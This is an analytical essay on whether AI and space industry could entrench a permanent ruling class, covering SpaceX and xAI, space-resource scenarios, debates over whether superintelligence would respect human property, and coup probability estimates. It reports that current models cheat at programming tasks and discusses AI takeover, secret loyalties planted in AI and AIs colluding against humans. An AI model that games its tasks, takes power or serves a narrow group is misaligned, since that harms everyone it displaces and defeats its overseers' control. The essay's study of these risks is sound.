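SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, has carried more than 80 per cent of the mass launched into orbit worldwide each year since 2023, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Everyone else, including China, launched the rest. SpaceX's share is so high partly because it launches its own Starlink satellites, which numbered roughly 9,600 in March 2026 and made up about three-quarters of all active manoeuvrable satellites. But the American government also depends on the company. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the government's 12 medium and heavy national security missions, and all five of NASA's crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station.

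Low costs make SpaceX hard to catch, because it could undercut even a newcomer that matched today's market price. Jacobs, in *Elon Musk merges xAI into SpaceX with plans for space-based AI infrastructure*, puts the company's internal cost for a Falcon 9 launch at about $15 million for some 20 tonnes, or about $750 per kilogram. The historical average price is $18,500 per kilogram, according to a NASA figure that SpaceX cites.

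In February 2026 SpaceX took over xAI, an AI company that had already absorbed the social network X. Elon Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO* reports that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The official reason was that AI would have to move into space to keep growing, but The Decoder suspects that money mattered more, because xAI was spending about $1 billion a month and had little revenue.

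Elon Musk now controls rockets, satellites, large data centres, an advanced AI model and a social network. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of SpaceX votes at 85.1 per cent before the share sale. SpaceX expected it to fall only to 82.4 per cent afterwards, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. According to the prospectus, he would own about 46 per cent of the shares, including some he has yet to earn. Investors would pay $75 billion for the new shares and get less than 1 per cent of the votes, so ordinary savers who bought them could share in the profits but would have almost no say in the company. Jewett and Hill (2026), in *SpaceX Set for IPO, Banking on Faith in Elon Musk*, reported that trading would begin on 12 June.

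SpaceX is much less dominant in AI than in rockets. The Decoder cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which 78 per cent of companies used OpenAI and 44 per cent used Anthropic, while xAI did not register. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic, a competitor, computing capacity that includes about 325,000 Nvidia chips, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. A full year of those payments would equal about 80 per cent of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months.

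SpaceX's closest private rival in rockets is Blue Origin, owned by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Its large New Glenn rocket first reached orbit in January 2025, by which time SpaceX had been reusing boosters for years. Bezos has also shown interest in data centres in orbit. China has its own space station, brought back samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024, and aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030. It is also planning a lunar base with Russia. China's rockets and AI come from different organisations, but the Communist Party could direct them all, so if China won the race, the result would look more like a dictatorship than rule by private owners.

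### Computing in orbit

SpaceX wants to run AI on satellites because solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight and need no connection to a power grid. It has asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million of these satellites, and it hopes to start as early as 2028. In its prospectus, SpaceX argues that "the future of AI will be determined by the control of the physical stack", meaning chips, data centres and power.

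The goal is to add 100 gigawatts of computing a year, about a hundred times the capacity of SpaceX's two big data centre complexes on Earth combined. This would require launching about a million tonnes a year. From its founding to March 2026, SpaceX launched about 7,400 tonnes. Its new Starship rocket is designed to carry 100 tonnes, so it would have to fly about 10,000 times a year, or 27 times a day. By June 2026, it had made 12 test flights and had not begun regular deliveries to orbit.

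SpaceX warns that computing in orbit and industry on the Moon "may not achieve commercial viability" (The Star, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, 2026). American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and the warnings protect them from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence of what SpaceX's managers expect. Doubts from outside the company may be more informative. Jacobs reports that many people in AI question whether orbital computing could be cheaper than large data centres on the ground, once launch, radiation shielding, maintenance and disposal are included.

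Even complete success would fall far short of the first-mover scenario. A hundred gigawatts is about half a per cent of the power people use today and a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. More importantly, every satellite would be built in a factory on Earth rather than by other satellites, with chips that SpaceX mostly buys from other companies. To change this, SpaceX has announced a chip factory project called Terafab with Tesla and Intel, and it wants to manufacture on the Moon and launch cargo from there with an electromagnetic catapult. But it has agreed only a general framework for Terafab with Tesla, and it lists lunar manufacturing and asteroid mining among industries that "do not exist today".

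### The space cartel and three other futures

Yap, Janssen and colleagues (2023), in *Four Alternative Scenarios of Commons in Space*, imagine what the next 50 to 100 years might bring if a few companies came to dominate. They sort possible futures by whether the first to arrive keep space resources or countries share them fairly, and by whether the rules for space take account of sustainability and justice on Earth.

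In the "Space Cartel" scenario, first arrivals keep what they take, and the rules are made without regard for Earth. Governments leave most space activity to rich companies, which regulate themselves and may collude. National authorities probably keep the formal power to decide, but they depend on the companies and rarely restrict them. Developing countries lose out, and the rich eventually abandon Earth. In the "Earth-centric Gold Rush", powerful countries and companies also compete for resources, but they justify this by citing Earth's needs, such as minerals for clean energy. In "Open Space", those in space share resources fairly while Earth deteriorates. Only in "Earth-Space Sustainability" are resources shared fairly and both Earth and space protected.

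The organisers of a 2022 online conference drew up the four outlines, then presented them at two workshop sessions. Participants came from six continents, and most were space specialists from universities or industry. They split into three groups representing governments, rich companies from leading space nations, and developing countries. Those who wanted to join the author team then attended two more sessions and wrote the detailed stories together.

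This method can help work out what a cartel would involve, but not how likely one is. The outlines included the cartel before any participant spoke, and Yap and colleagues assign no probabilities. They describe the cartel and the gold rush as extensions of business as usual, and say the two fairer futures would require deliberate political change. Events since 2022 fit that description fairly well, although a single company now has a larger share of launches than the word "cartel" suggests. The cartel scenario also does not depend on AGI, since its companies gain power because governments step back, which could happen even if ordinary people still did most of the work.

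### What governments can still do

*Space mining* warns that SpaceX could become an "unelected authoritarian corporate sovereign power" and that mining could make it stronger than any state. This is far-fetched for now. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, while the American government collects more than $5 trillion a year. The company is incorporated in Texas, and its factories, launch sites and executives are all subject to American courts and police. It needs a federal licence for every launch and permission from each country where it sells internet access. Its prospectus lists delays in getting these approvals among the main risks to the business.

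The government also funded much of SpaceX's growth. It gave the company $278 million in 2006 to develop cargo flights, followed by contracts worth billions, including a $5.9 billion military launch award in 2025. This funding gives officials leverage over SpaceX, but they have few alternatives to it. A president who grounded the company would also stop the country's astronaut flights and most of its military launches. The government could legally seize SpaceX's rockets in a crisis, but it would still need the company's engineers to fly them.

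Antitrust law could break up a monopoly, but it works slowly. Standard Oil controlled 90 per cent of American oil production in 1882, and the government did not break it up until 1911. An industry that doubled in size every year would grow about 500-million-fold in those 29 years. Officials would have to act while a space company was still small enough to regulate, and probably before voters saw any danger.

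Other countries have less influence. They can build their own rockets or refuse to license Starlink, but the treaty requires the US government to supervise American companies, and no court can compel it to do so. Any party can leave the treaty with a year's notice. Foreign regulators have some power over SpaceX as long as it needs customers in their countries, and American officials have more as long as it needs launch sites and factories in the United States. A company whose robots could mine, build and make chips in space would not need those customers, launch sites or factories, and its owner could ignore a cancelled licence unless a government could enforce the cancellation in space.

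## Whether human ownership would last, and how likely the scenario is

If no government could enforce the cancellation of a licence in space, none could protect the licence holder's property there either. The owner would have to rely on AI to guard it. The technofeudal scenario therefore assumes that machines far more capable than people will keep treating particular people as their owners indefinitely. Without that assumption, it hardly matters whether wealth shares would freeze, because the billionaires could lose everything along with everyone else.

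### The case against lasting ownership

Simon Lermen's *On owning galaxies* (2026) argues against the idea that people will exchange OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. Lermen argues that property rights are only entries in government databases and last as long as someone is strong enough to enforce them. The Aztecs were rich, but the Spanish had better weapons and took their gold. A superintelligence would be stronger than any state, and Lermen sees no reason for it to give the universe to people who might later replace it. Even if it nominally respected contracts, it could persuade people to sign everything away.

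Lermen also doubts that shareholders would do well if the AI worked as intended. A chief executive whose AI obeyed him personally would be unlikely to resign just because the board pointed out its legal right to dismiss him. An AI that cared about humanity as a whole would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

Trammell and Patel's essay drew similar reactions from other writers on AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared human legal title to a claim of ownership scrawled in crayon and waved at the sea. Oliver Habryka objected that property has not historically survived changes of this size.

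Distance makes enforcement even harder. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, nearby galaxies might not find out for millions of years. A central authority could not punish the conquest soon enough to deter anyone.

Lermen is right that ownership needs an enforcer. His examples show that a superintelligence could take everything, but whether it would try to depends on how people had trained it. In the discussion under his essay, he allowed that control might pass to an inner circle, which would have to be very small because its members could otherwise use the AI against each other. A tiny group would still rule, so much of his argument gives reason to doubt that shareholders would keep control but does not reduce the danger of concentrated power.

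### What happened to the landowners

Human owners could also lose their position without any theft. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital in nearly every society and usually ran the government too. Within one or two centuries they had lost most of their relative power, in many countries peacefully, even though industry needed huge investments and they had seemed well placed to own the factories and railways. Most of the growth came from new firms, whose founders often started with a small loan and reinvested the profits. Landowners could not easily invest in firms that did not exist yet or did not need their money.

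Today's shareholders could fall behind in the same way, even if their losses looked trivial at first. If the original owners lose 1 per cent of their share of the world's capital to newcomers in each round of investment, after n rounds they have 0.99^n of their original share, or about half after 69 rounds. If they lose 10 per cent each time, half is gone after seven rounds. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter. The original owners would probably still get richer in absolute terms.

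One weakness of the comparison is that the industrialists wanted wealth for themselves, whereas an AI that builds a new industry on its owner's behalf does not compete with the owner. Human owners would lose ground only if AIs could keep some of the proceeds, or if whoever ran the companies diverted them. Diversion is a realistic worry because managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know even more.

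### Alexander's reply

Alexander answered Lermen in the comments under *On owning galaxies*. He agreed that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned, but thought there was a strong possibility that AI would keep following a written specification as its developer intended. He expected the specification to resemble an employer's instructions to a good remote worker, such as serving users well, not breaking national law, and deferring to a corporate board, which would later include the government.

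On this view, nobody has to decide to preserve property, because the law already protects it and the AI obeys the law. Politicians ask their AI how to get through the transition safely and get extremely good advice. Most of the people in charge are rich and don't want to upset the social order, and anyone who did would have little time to organise a revolution.

Alexander thinks a chief executive would find it hard to make the AI serve him personally. He would have to replace his alignment team with people who were both loyal and extremely competent, then retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government. His company would also need a lead so large that its rivals could not respond even together. Alexander compares this to a hospital director trying to get the staff to poison the 1 per cent of patients he dislikes. One critic replied that Stalin took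 over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people, and that being a trillionaire is nothing compared with ruling the universe. Alexander answered that OpenAI's previous alignment teams had criticised its chief executive, Sam Altman, then left and founded competitors.

A commenter raised a better objection by asking whether a whole company might align its AI to its own interests at everyone else's expense. Employees would have less reason to expose such a plan because they would profit from it. Rival companies and the government could still intervene, but the obstacles inside the company would mostly disappear.

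Critics also doubted that today's methods would produce the obedience Alexander describes. Current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests that they have not fully absorbed their instructions. Alexander conceded that no existing method works in every situation, but argued that if people survive, they will have found a method that does, and that it might be a better version of today's. Lermen replied that OpenAI wrote its specification for chatbots, and that training a model to follow rules in familiar situations does not ensure that it would follow them when it could take over.

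Even if Alexander is right, shareholders may not end up in charge. He pointed Lermen to the less catastrophic ending of *AI 2027*, in which a committee of executives and officials controls the AI. Billionaires become trillionaires in that story but always rank below the few people who control the AI, so money could survive without remaining the main source of power.

Alexander's reply makes the premise believable by showing how existing fortunes could last through inertia. But the same inertia would preserve elections and tax law. An AI that respects a billionaire's shares because the law requires it would also help the government collect any taxes he owes.

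### Who would be afraid of being next

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that governments would take the owners' property even if AI worked perfectly. In a major war, a state might want a company's planes and factories, and the owners would have no army to stop it. Governments today have a reason not to seize property, because people stop working hard and investing if they expect to lose the proceeds. That reason would disappear with obedient machines, which would keep working under new owners. The essay also predicts that politicians and generals would later lose control themselves, because a state that waited for human decisions would lose to one that let AI make them.

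Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, is much more hopeful that human ownership would last, but only if AIs can own property themselves. He compares humans to Alaska, whose wealth is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 US states could change the constitution to seize it and would easily win a civil war. Assadi argues that they don't mainly because everyone would then wonder who was next, and the economy would collapse. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and took crops from peasants, and Lenin had to retreat from these policies within a few years. In Assadi's view, AIs with their own savings and contracts would have a similar reason to leave human property alone, even if they no longer needed human work. In an interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he adds that an AI that expected a newer model to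 replace it would want the law to protect those who no longer work.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose something similar for a different reason. They argue that without such rights, humans and AIs would each do best to permanently disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other did and even though the conflict would be very damaging. Letting AIs make contracts and hold property would give both sides more to gain from peace. Assadi notes that their proposal, unlike his, assumes AIs will want to buy human labour.

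Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes stronger than everybody else combined, since it would not need to reassure anyone. He puts the chance of an explosive improvement in AI from software alone at 5 to 10 per cent. His argument also fails if AIs can coordinate well enough to rob humans and still trust each other. Lermen expects roughly this, with AIs recognising one another's property but not humans'. Assadi replies that Amazon is far more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet does not rob him. But the ice cream seller can vote and has human police to protect him. Assadi's worst case is Tasmania, where British settlers and the native population shared no legal system and the settlers took everything.

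The disagreement is about whether seizing human property would frighten anyone production depends on. Obedient machines that own nothing would not be frightened, so human owners would lose the protection that property has today. AIs that own property might be, but because they save heavily, they could eventually own far more than any human. In that case, people might keep their property and live well on it for a very long time, but human owners would no longer be the ruling class.

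### Which outcomes would be technofeudal

The possible outcomes depend on whether AI is aligned and whom it answers to. The table assumes that AI already does nearly all the work.

| What the AI does | What happens to human ownership | Is it technofeudal? |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues aims nobody intended | It ends for rich and poor alike | No |
| Acts on its own moral judgement | It lasts only as far as the AI approves | Probably not |
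| Obeys one company | The company's leaders decide, and shareholders depend on them | Yes, unless one person takes all the power and rules as a dictator |
| Obeys a government | Whoever controls the government decides | Yes if officials and a few owners run it together, no if voters can still tax fortunes and remove officials |
| Obeys many users within the law | Existing property carries over | Only if taxes stay low and the largest owners come to control the state |

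AI that used its own moral judgement might equalize wealth immediately. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander imagines that it could instead wait a generation or two, so that the rich could enjoy their status and not feel robbed. A moral AI might conceivably approve of large inherited fortunes, but the AI would then hold power over the owners.

AI that obeys one company leads most directly to the technofeudal scenario. AI that obeys many users is the slowest route, because the owners would first have to outgrow everyone else and then win control of the state. A government could also change the outcome by taking over a company's AI, and a company whose AI ran the ministries could take over the government.

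### Published estimates

No survey or forecasting platform appears to have asked about the technofeudal scenario as a whole. The available judgements either don't include numbers or address a broader or narrower question.

Alexander has given the most direct opinion. In January 2025, he thought democratic taxation of the largest fortunes was "pretty likely". A year later, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Alexander, 2026), he described rule by oligarchs as a "tiny shoreline" between an ocean of annihilation and a continent of unlimited plenty. He gave no calculation to support this, and he was addressing well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared missing their last chance to get rich. Soon afterwards, in *Open Thread 415* (Alexander, 2026), he wrote that he had probably got the tone wrong, and called coups by AI executives, gradual disempowerment and oligarchy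 by a tiny number of people "serious concerns". This is compatible with his earlier description, since an unlikely outcome can still be worth preventing.

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, partly because the outcome would be so bad and because, by its count, only a few dozen people work on it. Its profile of the problem, which Rose Hadshar wrote in April 2025 and updated that December, calls some of the mechanisms "decently likely", including the replacement of workers and a feedback loop that gives one AI developer a large lead, but gives no overall probability. MacAskill and Moorhouse also treat a seizure of global power as a serious danger.

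In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, roughly the same as his figure for AI takeover, and calls the estimate "very made up". He reasons that a small number of companies will probably develop superintelligence and that their leaders will probably want more power. But he is less sure that one of them would do something as extreme as giving AI a secret loyalty, or that it would work. Armed forces would use hundreds of different AI systems, and a plotter might not be able to control them all. If two doubtful steps each have a 40 per cent chance, the chance of both is 16 per cent. Davidson wonders whether his figure should be higher, because a head of state, not just a company, could carry out a coup.

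The Future of Life Institute interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025) covers Davidson's estimates of the chance of a coup over the next five and 30 years. The summary in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives 10 per cent over 30 years. Only some coups would lead to a technofeudal future, because the plotters would also have to take over the economy, claim space and hold on to both. In the AXRP interview, Davidson considers China and Russia more vulnerable than the United States, but notes that the dictator of a weaker country might never get a share of the stars. He also thinks that without a coup the United States would probably not shut out everyone else.

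Forecasting platforms have asked broader questions. *Five Worlds of AI*, by Aaronson and Barak, describes five futures without assigning probabilities. In one, "AI-Dystopia", AI greatly increases surveillance and destroys jobs while enriching a small elite. On Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 230 forecasters gave this world a 24.7 per cent chance in July 2025, and 245 gave it 26.3 per cent a month later. But AI-Dystopia does not require superintelligence or space settlement, and an ordinary police state could qualify.

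Another question, Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), stood at 33 per cent in November 2025, with 59 forecasters. A singleton is a world with a single decision-maker at the top, which could be a democratic world government or an AI. A group of rival trillionaires would not count. Neither question resolves before 2050.

The closest thing to a direct estimate is one person's guess in a forum comment under Lermen's essay. The commenter gave a probability of more than 90 per cent to outcomes in which superintelligence ignores human property, and only 1 or 2 per cent to one in which something close to present ownership survives.

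### How the premises combine

The scenario requires several things to be true, so one way to estimate its likelihood is to multiply their probabilities. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

| Premise | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does nearly all work by 2100 | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| People keep control of the AI | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| A small group escapes taxes and political control | 15% | 30% | 50% |
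| The group claims most of the resources of space | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Its ownership lasts | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| **All five** | **0.2%** | **2.7%** | **16%** |

None of the numbers in the low and high columns is extreme, yet the results differ more than seventyfold. Even the premise with the most research behind it is very uncertain. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. In the same survey, they gave a 50 per cent chance that all human occupations could be automated by 2116.

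The middle result, a chance of a few per cent, fits the published opinions reasonably well. Alexander's "thin strip of shoreline" could describe a chance of that size, and Davidson's 10 per cent chance of a coup would shrink to about the same figure if most coups did not lead to lasting ownership of space.

However, multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Someone who considers the last two premises separately might give each 50 per cent. But if a group with obedient AI already ruled Earth, few people could stop it from claiming space or could take away its property, so 90 and 80 per cent might be more reasonable. The middle result then rises from 2.7 to 7.8 per cent. Other connections between the premises lower it. AI that can do everything is probably harder to control than weaker AI, and if the chance of keeping control is 30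 per cent instead of 60, the result falls from 7.8 to 3.9 per cent.

The speed of AI progress also affects several premises at once. Fast progress gives voters and rivals little time to react and makes a large lead for one group more likely. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and the last three premises each have a 60 per cent chance if progress is fast and a 10 per cent chance if it is slow. Each premise then has an average chance of 35 per cent. Multiplying these averages gives about 4 per cent for all three, but the correct figure is about 11 per cent, nearly all of it from the fast case. A person could therefore doubt each premise and still have good reason to worry that all three will come true.

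## Whether extreme inequality matters when everyone is rich

How much to worry about a small chance of the technofeudal scenario depends on how bad it would be. Some people who take the scenario seriously expect it to be quite pleasant, with a few owners having galaxies and everyone else living better than today's millionaires.

### A tiny share of an enormous economy

If an economy grows by a factor of G, giving everyone what they have now takes only 1/G of the new total. In *Open Thread 415*, Alexander calculates that after hundredfold growth, which he compares to the Industrial Revolution, redistributing 1 per cent of all wealth would keep people as well off as they are today. After the millionfold growth he associates with settling the solar system, 0.0001 per cent would be enough. He expects the world to manage this, because in the United States charity now redistributes about 2 per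 cent of income and government about 25 per cent. People with savings would not need the help, since hundredfold growth would turn $25,000 in shares into $2.5 million.

L Rudolf L fears the scenario much more than Alexander does, but he agrees that material comfort is probably not the problem. In the LessWrong version of his essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, he supposes that American billionaires give 1 per cent of their wealth to foreigners. Their fortunes would have to double about 16 times before that 1 per cent came to $500,000 for every person on Earth, which would take four years if they doubled every three months.

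A government could raise people's living standards, not just maintain them. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes the citizen's dividend in *AI 2040*, which starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million a year in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. The plan ties the payment to the production of computing power, so it grows with the economy.

The arithmetic is right about what generosity would cost, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay. It also assumes a constant population, although even a hundredfold increase would raise the cost after millionfold growth to only 0.01 per cent. Alexander himself warns that people in the first industries AI disrupts may have a very bad time before the growth arrives, possibly for longer than their savings last.

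Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander therefore tells his readers that their worst case under an oligarchy is "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies", meaning a moon that machines have made habitable. Such a pledge could provide more than a moon each, since a tenth of a single galaxy of 100 billion stars would be enough to give a star to each of the roughly eight billion people now alive, and Amodei would keep 90 billion. Alexander thinks that entering the AGI era with an eight-digit fortune instead of a six-digit one would bring little except pride, perhaps in a moon 20 per cent bigger than the neighbours'.

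Many people would accept extreme inequality if everyone were rich. Someone with a thousand times her present income, whose family no longer aged or fell ill, might not care who owned the Andromeda galaxy, as long as the political order was stable enough for her to enjoy her life in peace. Much of the disagreement is about whether the political order could be that stable.

### How long a fortune lasts

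A commenter on *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* asked what anyone could do with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half of one. Another replied that the whole planet might let him live twice as long.

Extra luxuries, such as a tenth mansion, soon add little to a person's life, but extra years of life may keep their value. Living and thinking both use up energy that can do work, and the reachable universe holds a limited amount of it. If every year of life uses the same amount, the owner of a thousand galaxies can live a thousand times as long as the owner of one, or do a thousand times as much thinking.

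Even the poorer owner would live for a very long time. At today's average energy use of about 2,500 watts per person, the Sun's lifetime output would support one person for roughly 10^33 years, if anyone could store it without loss. Near the end of that life, the owner would have the same reason to want more time as a dying person has today, and would know that others had plenty left, though it is hard to feel sorry for someone who gets 10^33 years when a neighbour gets 10^36. This objection to the inequality is convincing if late years are worth as much as early ones. It is weaker if life eventually becomes repetitive, because extra years would then add little.

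Inequality could affect people's abilities much sooner. Another commenter on the essay points out that people can now use their intelligence to earn money, but can buy very little intelligence with that money. After AGI this might reverse. The rich could then pay for better memory, more energy and quicker minds, and become more capable than everyone else.

A guaranteed high income would answer part of this objection, because it would pay for medicine, housing and any mental improvement with a fixed price. But if a mind that thinks twice as fast needs twice the computing power, the people who own the most will always be able to think the most. Even with a guaranteed income, the moon's owner would also depend on someone else's star, because a moon produces no light.

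### Living on someone else's goodwill

Even if the star's owner supplied the light forever and asked for nothing in return, the woman on the moon would still be unfree by the standard that the philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) sets out in *Domination and Subordination*. Pettit takes his idea of freedom from ancient Rome, where a slave remained a slave however much the master let him do. One person interferes with another's choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. A person who can do so at will dominates the other, even without ever using the power. Pettit gives the example of an employee who can speak out at election time only because her boss, who could fire her for it, allows it.

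The twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared free choice to having every door open. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who could shut the doors whenever he liked, so people can walk through only with his permission. Pettit's historical example, as reported in Princeton Alumni Weekly, is the American colonists, who rebelled against the British crown's power to tax them without consent even though the crown did not always use it.

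Pettit wants all citizens to have enough security, and equal security, in the choices that matter most in their society, such as speaking, associating with others, making contracts and moving home. This does not require equal wealth. His test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A society with trillionaires can pass this test if laws and social norms reliably prevent them from interfering with anyone. Pettit and the person who doesn't care who owns Andromeda therefore disagree less than it seems, since both can accept enormous fortunes under a secure political order. It is unclear whether such an order could survive when a few people own nearly everything and don't need anyone else's work, and the loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a strong reason to doubt it.

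A high income ends this dependence only if the recipients can enforce their right to it. If the income is charity, they still depend on the donors, and one of the essay's commenters doubts that the wealthy will stay generous to distant strangers through the cultural changes superintelligence would bring. Payments required by law are safer, unless the owners control the government.

People might not mind extreme inequality. L Rudolf L expects a future underclass to accept its position, as he thinks most feudal peasants did. Pettit would not count this acceptance as freedom, because if it were, a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison. That argument won't persuade someone who cares only about how people feel. But if the owners also controlled the AI that people used to learn about the world, contentment would be poor evidence that the arrangement was fair.

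### What the universe would be for

Extreme inequality could greatly limit civilisation even if everyone on Earth had a high income. If twenty people controlled 99 per cent of the reachable universe and used it in ways that benefited nobody else, civilisation would be a hundredth of the size it might have been, or its members would live a hundredth as long. Most people would think a similar loss was terrible if a misaligned AI caused it by sparing the solar system and turning everything else into paperclips, however well the survivors lived.

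How much the waste matters depends partly on whether it is good to create additional happy people. People who think it is will see an almost unlimited loss. The loss is much smaller for those who care only about people who will exist anyway, though they might still want the extra years of life.

Concentrated ownership also need not lead to waste. If, for illustration, each owner independently had a one in ten chance of using resources well, the expected share put to good use would be 10 per cent with either twenty equal owners or eight billion. With twenty, there would be a 12 per cent chance (0.9^20) that all the resources went to waste, while with eight billion the share used well would almost certainly be very close to 10 per cent. Concentration therefore makes the outcome less certain, but it makes the average result worse only if the people who end up with everything care less about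 others than most people do, which is plausible if they had to fight for it. A larger number of owners could also gain more from trading, each using some resources for what another values, although Forethought notes that cheating would be difficult to detect between galaxies.

If the reachable galaxies were divided in proportion to people's wealth today, they would have hundreds of millions of owners rather than twenty. A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay puts world wealth at $500 trillion, and estimates of the number of reachable galaxies range from about 10 billion to 20 billion. One galaxy would therefore correspond to between $25,000 and $50,000, so Alexander's saver with $25,000 would get between half a galaxy and a whole one, instead of a moon. People with nothing would get nothing. Ownership would narrow to twenty people only if the wealth gap kept growing for a long time or a small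 group seized control.

### The end of ambition

L Rudolf L complains that readers took his essay to be mainly about inequality between people. He worries most about a static society with a permanent ruling caste.

He argues that exceptional talent is currently hard to buy. The Wright brothers beat Samuel Langley's well-funded aircraft project with the resources of a bicycle shop. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000 and founded Blue Origin two years before SpaceX existed, yet SpaceX overtook it. (A commenter disputes that SpaceX was ever the poorer company.) Talented people are hard to identify and often care more about their work than about an investor's offer. AI removes these obstacles, because anyone who can pay for the computers can run copies of the best AI researcher. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies without having to find founders.

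He expects the same to happen to scientists and probably to intellectuals, whose ideas would compete with a huge number of AI-made ones. Politics might last longest, since people may insist on human politicians. This would disappoint ambitious people, but it also matters because those who already have money and power rarely want big changes.

One commenter objects that Roman emperors, medieval lords and Gilded Age industrialists also thought their positions were permanent, and technology disrupted all of them. But those elites had rivals who could use the new technology better. If the owners have the best AI, any disruptive invention will probably be theirs. Others argue that some ambitions will survive, since people still play chess although computers play it better, and somebody will be the first human to stand on each new planet. Alexander adds that there are many kinds of status, and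 that Dolly Parton's does not depend on being as rich as Bezos.

Equality would not solve all of this. If AI outperforms people at everything, nobody can make a great scientific discovery unaided, even if everyone owns the same number of stars. Concentrated ownership adds a second loss, because people can no longer change how their society works. A high income would let them spend their lives on chess or mountaineering, and many would be happy to, but it would not give them any influence over the people in charge.

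### Racing to get rich in time

The belief that AGI will permanently fix everyone's position in society could do harm even if it is false. It gives people a reason to take reckless risks now and to oppose safety measures that might delay them getting rich. Alexander wrote about the moon partly to calm this fear. He points out that nobody has to join an AI company to avoid serfdom, since anyone can buy shares in Google. L Rudolf L would be sad if a reader responded to his essay by taking a job in quantitative finance.

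How people expect the losers to live makes a difference here. Imagine the head of an AI company who values becoming an owner at 100 and a catastrophe at 0. If she races, she has a 50 per cent chance of becoming an owner provided that no catastrophe happens, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If she pauses for safety work, the figures are 20 and 5 per cent. Let d be the value she puts on life as a non-owner:

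racing = 0.90 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × d)

pausing = 0.95 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × d)

Pausing is better if d is 90 (87.4 to 85.5), but racing is better if d is 50 (67.5 to 57). With these invented numbers, she prefers pausing once d is above about 84. A guaranteed high income would therefore reduce the pressure to race, but only if people trusted the guarantee before AGI arrived. It would do little to restrain someone who wants to rule, or a government that fears losing its independence. Nobody has measured how many people in AI take risks for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

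### Three ways to settle the galaxy

Alexander's settler cases in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* show why income alone is a poor guide to whether extreme inequality matters. In each, much depends on whether people can leave and on who ensures they can.

The god-kings would have to offer good conditions to attract subjects, and Alexander adds that people could also stay on Earth or pool their resources and do something else. This gives settlers real bargaining power before they board the ship, but any children born in the colony will not have chosen its ruler. After arrival, settlers keep their bargaining power only as long as they can go elsewhere. Leaving would require a ship, another colony willing to admit them and years of travel, since the nearest star is more than four light years from the Sun. If the ruler owns all the ships, he is Pettit's doorkeeper, and people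 can leave only with his permission. He could also discourage them from leaving by letting them hear only bad news about other colonies.

A high income would not help settlers leave if the ruler paid it or if nobody else accepted his currency. They would need a right to passage that someone other than the ruler could enforce on the spot, since help from another star might take decades. Forethought proposes sending a guardian AI with every probe. The guardian's core rules would protect property and prevent the destruction of the universe and suffering on an astronomical scale, but colonies would otherwise govern themselves. Unless people added a right to leave, the guardian might protect the ruler's ownership of the ships without helping settlers who wanted passage.

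In one scenario, the owners of space resources settle the galaxy with their descendants, and everyone else stays on Earth. The Gini coefficient would be very low, as Alexander expects, but mostly because the descendants would far outnumber the people on Earth. If eight billion people, the whole present population of the world, owned nothing and eight trillion descendants had equal shares, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.001, close to perfect equality.

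This case largely answers the objection about waste, because the galaxy would be full of people who might live very well. It is much less reassuring about the people left on Earth. With a high income they could live comfortably there, but they would have nowhere else to go if the owners had claimed every other star. They could be free in Pettit's sense if they controlled their own sunlight and could defend themselves, but if the owners also held the space around the Sun, everyone on Earth would live at the owners' mercy. The descendants might not be free either, since an owner who designed them could make them unlikely ever to want to leave.

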